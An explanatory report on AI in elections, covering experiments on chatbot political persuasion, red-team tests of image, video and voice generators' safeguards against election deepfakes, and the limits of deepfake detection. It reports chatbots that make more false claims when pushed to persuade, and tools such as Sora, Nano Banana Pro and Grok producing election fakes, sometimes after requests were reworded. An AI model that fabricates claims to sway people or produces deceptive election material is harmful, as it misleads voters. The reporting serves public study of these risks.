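The small gain from tailoring goes against a common fear that AI will sway voters mainly by exploiting personal data. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US studies in which tailored messages were likewise not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

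Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but in the *Science* study, conversations were about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The difference was 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. This may be because longer exchanges leave room for more factual claims. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Methods designed to appeal to people's values or draw out their experiences were less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

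### More claims, and more false ones

Models told to use facts made many more factual claims, but a smaller share of those claims were true. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly in two separate experiments. An AI model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

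Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The average effect would rise from 9.4 to 15.9 points, and would be 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. A participant would therefore read roughly seven inaccurate claims (22.5 × 0.30) instead of roughly one (5.6 × 0.16).

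The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts making some up, Waldron reports. If he is right, a campaign could spread falsehoods unintentionally by asking its chatbot for as much evidence as possible.

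People are poor at noticing when a conversation partner makes inaccurate claims. In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people experienced in persuasion (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Participants who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

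### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, these researchers had AI models and several groups of people argue for the same ten British policies by text. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI models averaged about 13 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. After the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they reached 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

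The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the researchers changed the amount of text directly, this experiment is stronger evidence for the role of information than the correlations in the *Science* study. It doesn't separate the effect of the number of claims from other effects of speed and length, such as giving people less time to think of objections.

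In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, compared with a third or more after one month in the earlier experiments. A conversation in the last week of a campaign is therefore likely to matter more than one months earlier.

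### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. Talking to a chatbot about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These figures are percentages of people, not points on an opinion scale.

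The researchers found no significant correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, but they could compare only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate one. Telling the chatbot to provide information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. Letting the chatbot combine all the strategies worked best, with an effect of 23.7 points.

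Further analysis suggests this is because opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. A party could therefore gain by using a chatbot to get its own supporters to the polls, even if the chatbot changed no one's mind. The petition experiments can't show whether this would work, because voting takes much more effort than filling in an online form.

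In a similar test with money, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

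### Correcting election rumours

A persuasive chatbot can also argue against false claims. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could prepare people for election rumours before they read them. The experiment, led by the California Institute of Technology, is reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. Its first wave ran in the twelve days before the 2024 US presidential election and included 5,432 registered voters.

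Participants either read an article written by GPT-4o or talked to a chatbot that used the same material. Some received material rebutting rumours about noncitizens voting or dead people on the electoral roll, while a control group received neutral material on other election topics. Everyone then read two real articles that made these false claims and rated their agreement with the claims from 0 to 10.

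Agreement rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 among people who received the rebuttals, a difference of 0.32, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In the second wave, a week after the election, 4,385 people answered again and the difference was 0.20. The rebuttals also reduced belief in the rumours that a participant's material had not mentioned, by nearly half a point in both waves.

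The rebuttals raised trust in the national vote count by 0.16 points at first, but after the election this effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Meanwhile, Trump's victory made Republicans much more confident in the count, a swing several times larger than the original effect. Such large changes in opinion can make a small effect hard to detect in an experiment held during an election.

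Articles and chatbots reduced belief in the rumours by similar amounts. However, only 624 people received articles, compared with 4,808 who used the chatbot, so the researchers could have detected only a large difference. The result is also compatible with the advantage for conversation in the *Science* study, because Linegar and colleagues gave their chatbot a script and the same core information as the article, whereas the persuasive chatbots in the *Science* study could keep adding new claims. For an election office that wants to correct a known rumour, a web page may work about as well as a chatbot and cost less.

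AI arguments can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Waldron reports that in a third study by Rand and colleagues, the arguments did this even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than any special trust in AI. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

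### From a paid survey to an election

The results are consistent enough to show that a single conversation with a chatbot can change political views. Estimating how many votes this would change requires several more steps.

A campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot, which Rand calls a high bar. Participants in the *Science* study could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they continued for seven turns and nine minutes on average, which suggests many found the conversation interesting. However, they had already signed up for a paid study, and people who avoid politics might close the chat window at once or never open it.

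If 5% of an electorate talk to a party's chatbot and move an average of 10 points towards the party, the average shift across the whole electorate is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If a third of that effect lasts until polling day a month later, about 0.2 points remain. Reaching twice as many people would help the party as much as making the chatbot twice as persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that online content generally varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

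Campaigns can reach people more easily by text message. US campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and some reportedly already use AI to hold conversations with voters. But a voter may give an unexpected text only a few seconds, while the conversations in the 2025 and 2026 experiments on opinions had a median length of 14 minutes. Telling people that a message comes from AI may not protect them, since earlier research found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

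Rival campaigns would also respond. Each participant in the US election experiment talked with a chatbot that argued for only one side, but a voter in a real campaign would also see advertisements, news and perhaps the other party's chatbot. If both parties reached the same voters with equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect could cancel out. Vargiu and Nai add that people outside an experiment can ignore a source they don't like.

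The election experiments measured what people said about candidates and how they intended to vote, not the votes they cast. A committed Trump voter who moves 4 points towards Harris will usually still vote for Trump. The effect on the result depends on how many voters were close to changing their minds, which an average shift doesn't show. In the British policy experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. American voters are unlikely to switch presidential candidates nearly as easily, since the effects on their opinions were much smaller.

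### When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade

General-purpose chatbots don't have the same problem reaching people, because hundreds of millions already use them each week and some of their conversations are about politics. These users chose to have the conversation, and they may not expect the chatbot to favour a side.

Most of the experiments above gave the chatbot a position to defend, so we can learn little from them about the size of this effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite two other studies as evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots can also shift political views. Rand warns that accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out, and a user who asked only for facts has less reason to look for what is missing.

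If many people ask the same chatbot about a policy, a small slant in its answers could affect more voters than a highly persuasive campaign chatbot that few people use. The chatbot's developer would then have influence even if every party had equal access to persuasive AI, because it decides which positions its models will generate arguments for.

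## Whether AI tools will make deepfakes of politicians and elections

Most AI companies forbid using their image, video and voice tools to make deceptive election content. To test whether the companies enforce these rules, researchers ask the tools for fakes and count how many they get.

### How a generator produces a likeness

An image generator learns from a huge collection of pictures and their descriptions. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* explains that it is meant to produce new content that resembles the patterns in that collection. Many generators start with random visual noise and remove it in small steps, each bringing the picture closer to the written request. A president appears in thousands of captioned news photographs, so a model can learn the president's face much as it learns what a ballot box looks like.

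A model's training data may not include pictures of a particular county clerk, but many tools let users start from a photograph. Google's image editor Nano Banana can change one part of a photo while leaving the rest intact, or blend several photos, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

Video generators have to keep a face consistent from one frame to the next. Swapping a face in a video once took hours and technical skill, but OpenAI's Sora 2 could turn one line of text into a realistic scene of up to 25 seconds with sound, according to The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*.

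A voice-cloning tool copies features such as pitch and accent from a recording of someone speaking, then reads out new text in a similar voice. There are plenty of public recordings of politicians and election officials to copy from. *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, Howard's presentation to California legislators, used an AI version of Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, to show how such footage could become a fake announcement about voting. A fake recording of Joe Biden used in robocalls in January 2024 reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024).

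### Where a company can stop a fake

A company can use software to check requests before the tool generates anything and refuse those on prohibited subjects, such as election fraud. But the software checks only the request, not what the user will do with the result. The same picture of someone posting ballots could illustrate a voting guide or a false accusation.

Many companies also block requests for named people. In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests to depict the candidates on the two main parties' presidential tickets, according to a figure cited by Greene (2025). The figure doesn't show how many requests got through or how many of the rejected ones were harmless. A list of names may cover presidents but miss local candidates, and it doesn't stop fake scenes with no famous person in them. A strict block also prevents satire and politicians'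 use of their own likeness. Robinson's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* discusses an AI-made campaign video by Andrew Cuomo that was not meant to pass as real.

After an AI tool generates a picture, video or sound clip, a second program can check it for a known face or voice, or a government seal. The program may not recognise less prominent people, and it usually can't determine from the file alone whether the event took place.

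The remaining safeguard is to allow the fake but mark it as AI-made. A visible mark, such as a logo in the corner, is easy to understand but may not survive editing. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern in the image that software can detect. A signed record is information attached to the file, such as which tool made it. The toolmaker adds a cryptographic signature so that other software can check whether the record has been altered. The main standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. All these marks depend on the toolmaker adding them, so a file without one may still be fake.

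### Scoring a tool's safeguards

Researchers usually write a fixed list of requests for deepfakes, which they hope the tool will refuse. They submit each request and judge whether the result is a convincing fake. The score is the share of requests that produce one.

Trying a request more than once raises the share of requests that produce a fake. If a tool randomly granted 30% of attempts, researchers who tried each request up to three times would get a fake for about 66% of the requests (1 − 0.7³). Real filters are less random, because they refuse some requests every time, but a rate based on one attempt still measures something different from a rate based on three.

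NewsGuard's October 2025 test of Sora 2 shows how the choice of claims and the number of attempts affect the score. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, asked for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. If Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice. They left out six claims about named public officials because OpenAI's policy was to block videos of public figures. The last two rows of the table show what the score would have been if they had included those six and Sora had refused them all.

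| Claims | Attempts | Claims that produced a video | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, without named officials | One | 11 | 55% |
| 20, without named officials | Up to three | 16 | 80% |
| 26, with named officials (hypothetical) | One | 11 | 42% |
| 26, with named officials (hypothetical) | Up to three | 16 | 62% |

NewsGuard's headline figure of 80% is based on only 20 claims, so the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 58% to 92%. That interval does not account for any bias in how the claims were chosen.

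The grading also involves judgement. Some of the Sora videos had mismatched lip movements or abrupt changes between frames, but Rubinson and Chomnalez concluded that an unsuspecting viewer might still believe them. They did not test this on a sample of viewers.

### The tests of 2024

In the best-known early test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, gave 40 election requests to Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* reports that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, including images of Donald Trump in handcuffs and Joe Biden in a hospital bed. All four companies' terms prohibited misleading images, and ChatGPT Plus expressly barred images of politicians, as the BBC's *AI can be easily used to make fake election photos* noted.

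Midjourney produced fakes at the highest rate, 65%, although its guidelines banned images intended to influence an election (CCDH (2024)). If each tool received every request once, Midjourney produced 26 of the roughly 66 fakes, and the other three tools averaged about 33%. Stability AI, which owns DreamStudio, said it had just updated its policy to ban disinformation explicitly and was still implementing the change, according to CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*. Midjourney still made deceptive images of Biden and Trump in a later CCDH test, according to TAG24's *AI tool creates deceptive Biden and Trump images despite bans*. TAG24 also reported that CCDH had used six voice-cloning tools to produce convincing disinformation in the voices of American and European politicians.

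In August 2024, X gave users of its chatbot Grok an image generator with relatively few restrictions. Its rules did not stop it from depicting Trump and Kamala Harris holding weapons, but NPR (2024) noted garbled text, unnatural lighting and a poor likeness of Harris. At that stage, these flaws offered some protection by making the images less convincing.

### Sora and Nano Banana Pro

By late 2025, the fakes were much better. In NewsGuard's test, Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, including three about fraud in Moldova's September election. One showed an election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. Most of the 16 videos looked like news broadcasts, with a presenter reading out the false claim, and each usually took less than five minutes to make.

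This test provides little evidence about deepfakes of politicians in the strict sense because of the excluded claims. Sora blocked requests that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On 10 October, a different request produced a video of a man who resembled him, but it failed when the testers repeated it on several accounts five and six days later. OpenAI may have tightened the filter in between, or the filter may have been inconsistent.

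OpenAI's spokesperson Niko Felix said the company prohibited misleading impersonation and acted when it detected misuse. He pointed to Sora's moving watermark, its C2PA records and an internal search tool that could trace videos back to Sora. He did not answer Rubinson and Chomnalez's question about how easily people could remove the watermark.

Google's Nano Banana Pro, released on 20 November 2025, did worse than Sora, illustrating all 30 false claims that NewsGuard tested, including claims about politicians (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). With only 30 claims tested, the true rate on similar claims could be as low as about 89%. The comparison with Sora is still informative because the Sora list left out named officials, whom Sora's filter was supposed to block. Each Nano Banana Pro image carried a visible mark and a SynthID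 watermark, as PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) reported.

There is less recent evidence on audio. In a NewsGuard test of three audio bots, ChatGPT and Gemini readily produced audio containing false claims, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined. A bot that will read out a false claim won't necessarily imitate a politician's voice, so the test doesn't update CCDH's voice-cloning result.

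### The tools of late 2026

The Brennan Center's 2026 report found that chatbots rejected election conspiracy theories in text, and also tested whether AI tools would make false evidence for them. The researchers first asked chatbots for 100 image descriptions based on familiar election falsehoods. Most refused, saying this would spread disinformation. Grok wrote them. It warned that some could lead to civil unrest but also said that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that in later runs Grok left out that remark and still wrote the descriptions. This part of the test measured whether Grok would help plan a campaign of fakes, but did not test the safeguards on its image generator.

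The researchers then tried the descriptions on image generators and other tools. All six image generators tested in the spring made fake election material, including images of a person pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on people registering to vote. Norden said the tools often added convincing details nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials. The text in the images, which might have shown they were fake a couple of years earlier, was now very convincing.

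"Six out of six" is a less demanding measure than NewsGuard's percentages, because a tool counts as failing even if it refuses most requests. Norden said only that each tool created "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. Many of these items show invented scenes rather than real people, so they count as deepfakes under the European Commission's broad definition but not the narrower one.

Some tools changed one detail of a request instead of refusing it outright. When asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, the video and image tool Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. Ahmed considers this weak protection because the change is easy to reverse, and suggests that a plain refusal may sometimes be better.

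When the Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October 2026, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies that had made real safety improvements (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*). In the spring, ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes, and its fast version had made a fake Homeland Security memo that the slower version refused to make without a label. By October, the fast version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused altogether. OpenAI says it now turns requests for scenes of election interference into illustrations, which allows social commentary while reducing the risk that someone mistakes the picture for evidence.

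Gemini and Meta AI got worse. Gemini's images were more realistic than in the spring and no longer had a visible mark, though they kept the invisible one. Meta AI had refused in April to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting, but it now made one, though some of the text was garbled. The other three tools changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

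Days later, OpenAI did much worse in a test with different requests. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator made images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center had asked mostly for evidence of election fraud, which OpenAI's cartoon rule covers. An embarrassing fake of a candidate shows no interference with voting and may not trigger the rule. If so, OpenAI had restricted one kind of fake but not another that matters at least as much to the candidate concerned. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that the generator also readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders.

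Norden said the major AI companies were all receptive when the Brennan Center contacted them about its report, but he was less encouraged by their record on earlier promises. Before the 2024 elections, AI companies signed an accord in Munich on protecting elections from AI, but he could no longer find its website or any recent reporting on what the companies had done.

### Whether the marks reach the voter

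A mark helps only if it is still there when someone sees the picture and the viewer or the platform can read it. Social networks often compress uploaded files and may discard attached information, so OpenAI marks its images with both C2PA records, which can hold more information, and SynthID watermarks, which it says can survive screenshots and other changes. It gives no figures for how often either survives an upload. Researchers could measure this by posting marked files on each platform, downloading them again, and counting how many still had the mark and how many the platform had labelled.

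Labeling on social media depends partly on whether these records survive. Meta's election plan relies on signals such as C2PA to identify and label AI-made material, and Meta can't use a record that has disappeared. Even a mark that survives may not keep people from being fooled. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos that had gone viral with the watermark still visible, and many users apparently believed them.

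California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to put information about an image's origin in the file and to offer the public a free detection tool. But it doesn't require that other companies' tools be able to read this information. OpenAI's public checker, for example, looks for marks from OpenAI's own products. A voter who receives a suspicious picture may not know which company's tool to try, and a negative result from one tool doesn't rule out that another company's AI made the picture.

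Chatbots often fail to detect AI-made images and videos. In a NewsGuard test summarised in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026), they missed 78% to 95% of unmarked Sora videos. The Brennan Center found that chatbots still failed to spot AI-made images after the California law took effect. According to Norden, only Gemini read the information in the file and improved because of it. Its responses also included a caveat that this information alone could not settle whether a picture was real.

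## Deepfakes in circulation: how many there are, whether they are detected, and what they do to voters

Tests of image and video generators show how easily someone can make an election fake, but not how many fakes voters see. Published totals cover only the fakes that somebody noticed, so they miss videos shared in private chats or deleted by platforms before anyone recorded them.

### What each kind of count leaves out

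Incident databases collect cases from the news. The OECD runs one that groups press articles about the same event into a single entry, so it misses fakes that no journalist covers and may count several similar videos as one. An entry also doesn't show that a fake affected voters. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025) classifies one fake as harmful partly because it "can affect voters' decisions", but gives no data on whether it did. Some fakes of politicians have nothing to do with votes, such as the one made for money in the OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Uses Irish Presidential Candidate's Likeness to Promote Fraudulent Investments* (2025).

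Fact-checkers' archives also cover false text and conventionally edited video, so researchers can use them to compare AI fakes with older kinds. But fact-checkers have limited time and tend to choose claims that are already spreading, so they may never check a fake about a county commissioner. Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes by users, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The number of archived fakes could therefore fall just because fewer people are checking.

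Advertising libraries are public databases of the political ads that platforms have run. They omit anything posted without payment, which includes most viral fakes. The Australian media researchers Angus and Andrejevic add that the libraries give some demographic breakdowns but reveal little about how algorithms choose an ad's audience, or which combination of ads any one person saw. Researchers can use a library to confirm that a misleading ad ran, but not to find out whether undecided voters saw it.

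### The 78 cases of 2024

The best-known count from 2024 is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world, and judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive. Of 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve campaign material. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

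The other 39 cases included four financial scams. Excluding the scams, 35 of the 74 political cases (47%) were deceptive. Despite the title, some of the 78 cases were not deepfakes. The database included chatbots' wrong answers, and one supposed AI video actually featured a hired actor.

The low number of cases worldwide could mean that election deepfakes were rare or that the database missed most of them, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A list by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, had 133 entries, but it started in September 2023.

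Comparing AI with older methods gives a better idea of how much it mattered. The News Literacy Project, a US nonprofit cited by Kapoor and Narayanan, found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or false captions, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. In one cheap fake from India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, making him seem to predict his opponent's victory.

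Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that the content in each deceptive case would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They conclude that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation, because reaching an audience is harder than making the content. Their estimates apply best to single recordings. Someone who wanted a different fake for each of 300 towns would save much more by using AI, although each fake would still need an audience.

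### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, US campaigns were spending large sums to show voters AI-made content. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published running totals of the ads it identified as at least partly AI-made.

| Total published in | Ads | Estimated spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
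| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

The May share comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the October figures come from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put total spending at more than 3,000 times that of 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

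Such spending did grow, but the multiple is very sensitive to missed campaigns because researchers found less than $50,000 of it in 2024. If they missed one $500,000 campaign that year, the true multiple would be about 340.

The totals count an ad's full estimated spending even if AI supplied only a background shot of a handshake, so the $187 million does not measure what campaigns spent on deepfakes. The totals are also modest by the standards of American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts advertising in Senate races alone at $463 million for the two weeks to 11 October, more than three times what the group had found for AI ads in the whole campaign.

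The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in ads the project was already tracking. It calls the result an undercount. Unlabelled ads with convincing AI footage are harder to find than ads with disclaimers, so the true share of AI ads without disclaimers is probably higher than 70%.

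A missing disclaimer isn't necessarily illegal or misleading, and no federal rule requires one. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed some kind of law on AI in political ads, most commonly requiring a label on deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). An AI-made handshake between two imaginary people would not normally count as a deepfake.

### Open use, mockery and deception

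Many campaigns use AI openly. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how John Reid, a Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she refused to debate him. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate rather than attack one, because this lowers their reputational and legal risks. This suggests that such risks limit deceptive fakes more than the quality of the tools does.

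Ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, are harder to classify. In March 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a realistic video of him reading aloud his old posts on X. PolitiFact (2026) reported that he had written the posts but that the footage was AI-made. The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner, and a viewer who missed them would wrongly think he had read the posts on camera.

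A later ad by his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-made Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Many viewers would recognise the crayon as mockery but could still take the monologue for his real views. Both ads fit the definition of a deepfake, since they show a real person doing something he did not do. Anyone counting deceptive ads would have to decide whether genuine words in fabricated footage qualify.

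### A fake withdrawal in Ireland

There is much less doubt about a video that circulated on Facebook in the last week of Ireland's presidential election of October 2025. It imitated a news bulletin by the national broadcaster, RTÉ. An AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed this as a fake crowd cried "No, Catherine". A fake correspondent then said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that her rival, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically.

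*Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. It stayed up for almost 12 hours. Meta removed the account behind it, "RTÉ News AI", two days before the election, after the *Irish Independent* contacted the company. The head of Ireland's Electoral Commission later told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the fake "within minutes of it appearing online", RTÉ reported. Both reports can be true, because the commission could have found the video hours before Meta removed it. Several fake bulletins also appeared across YouTube and Facebook, so the reports may concern different copies.

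The Connolly video was unusual. ISD and the Hope and Courage Collective, an Irish campaign group, found 43 posts with AI-made media about the election, most of it low quality, according to RTÉ's *Investigation finds 172 false claim instances during Presidential Election*. Only 14% of the posts (about six) carried an AI label. The 172 in the title is a separate count of false posts, some of which claimed that the nomination process was rigged.

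Platforms often left such material online even after researchers had reported it. During the campaign, the Irish branch of the European Digital Media Observatory could flag posts for priority review. Platforms acted on half of the AI-generated items it flagged, but on only 13 of 85 items of electoral disinformation, according to FuJo's *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted* (2026). A convincing fake that names a candidate and a broadcaster clearly breaks the rules against impersonation, so it is easier for moderators to judge than a false claim in someone's own words, which can be made without AI.

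### How well detectors work outside the laboratory

Software detectors look for traces that generators leave in a file. Developers train and test these detectors on collections of known fakes, and many score very well on them. Fakes in circulation may come from generators that aren't represented in those collections, and platforms compress and resize uploads, which can blur the traces.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested leading open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier test sets. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A 50% fall would take a detector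 from a near-perfect 0.96 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

The best commercial deepfake detector was right 82% of the time, compared with 61% to 69% for three open-source models that researchers had trained further on similar material (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*). Castaneda and colleagues raised the accuracy of one older open-source method by 18 points, to 81%, by adjusting its training settings. Some of the commercial lead therefore came from careful tuning rather than better technology.

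Political deepfakes are no easier to detect. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes that people had shared on social media since 2018. Paid tools again did better than free ones, but all of them struggled, and simple changes to a file could defeat them, especially with video. These collections also contain few or no fakes from the newest generators, so a detector's 2024 score is a poor guide to how well it would detect a Sora video. Researchers therefore keep having to build new tests, such as *CivicBench* (2026) for AI-generated political video.

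### People and chatbots as detectors

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, no commercial detector was as accurate as trained forensic analysts. Most voters don't have the training or time to examine suspicious files the way those analysts do.

Surveys of ordinary people mostly record how confident they are in detecting AI-generated content. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center they were not confident they could do so (Capital News Service, *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI*, 2026). In an October 2026 poll, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, 2026).

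The second figure could be too high or too low. Someone who believed a fake and never found out would answer no, while someone who was briefly unsure about an obvious parody might answer yes. A proper measurement would show people a mixture of real and fake videos and count both the fakes they believed and the real videos they called fake, because a test that counted only the first mistake would give a perfect score to someone who called every video fake.

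NewsGuard's test of chatbots has the same problem. The chatbots missed most unmarked Sora videos, so a voter who asks a chatbot whether such a video is real will often get false reassurance. But the test did not measure how often chatbots mistake genuine footage for AI-made video.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 campaign videos are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and clears 95% of real videos. It flags 90 of the 100 fakes, but also 5% of the 9,900 real videos, which is 495. The share of its alarms that are right is

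90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of fakes and for a weaker detector that is right 82% of the time on both real and fake videos.

| Share of videos that are fake | Correct alarms, stronger detector | Correct alarms, weaker detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4% |
| 10% | 67% | 34% |
| 50% | 95% | 82% |

A platform that scanned every upload would be in the first row, and if it deleted everything the stronger detector flagged, it would remove more than five real videos for each fake. A fact-checker who examines only videos that readers have reported as suspicious may be closer to the last row, and could get useful results from the same software. The detector is more reliable when it clears a video than when it flags one. In the first example, only 10 of the 9,415 videos it cleared were fake.

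Viewers may still be misled by a video that a deepfake detector classifies correctly. In 2024, right-wing accounts in Britain shared a video in which the Labour MP Rachael Maskell told a crowd that mass migration must "keep going". Her lips didn't seem to match her words, and the BBC logo appeared to move, which suggested the video was AI-generated. Verdict reports that the footage was genuine but came from a 2015 rally for refugees. A perfect detector would have classified the video as genuine, but viewers would still have thought the speech was new.

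### Dismissing real footage as fake

Because convincing fakes exist, a politician can deny something that really happened. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical about most fears of AI misinformation, list it among the real dangers of synthetic media.

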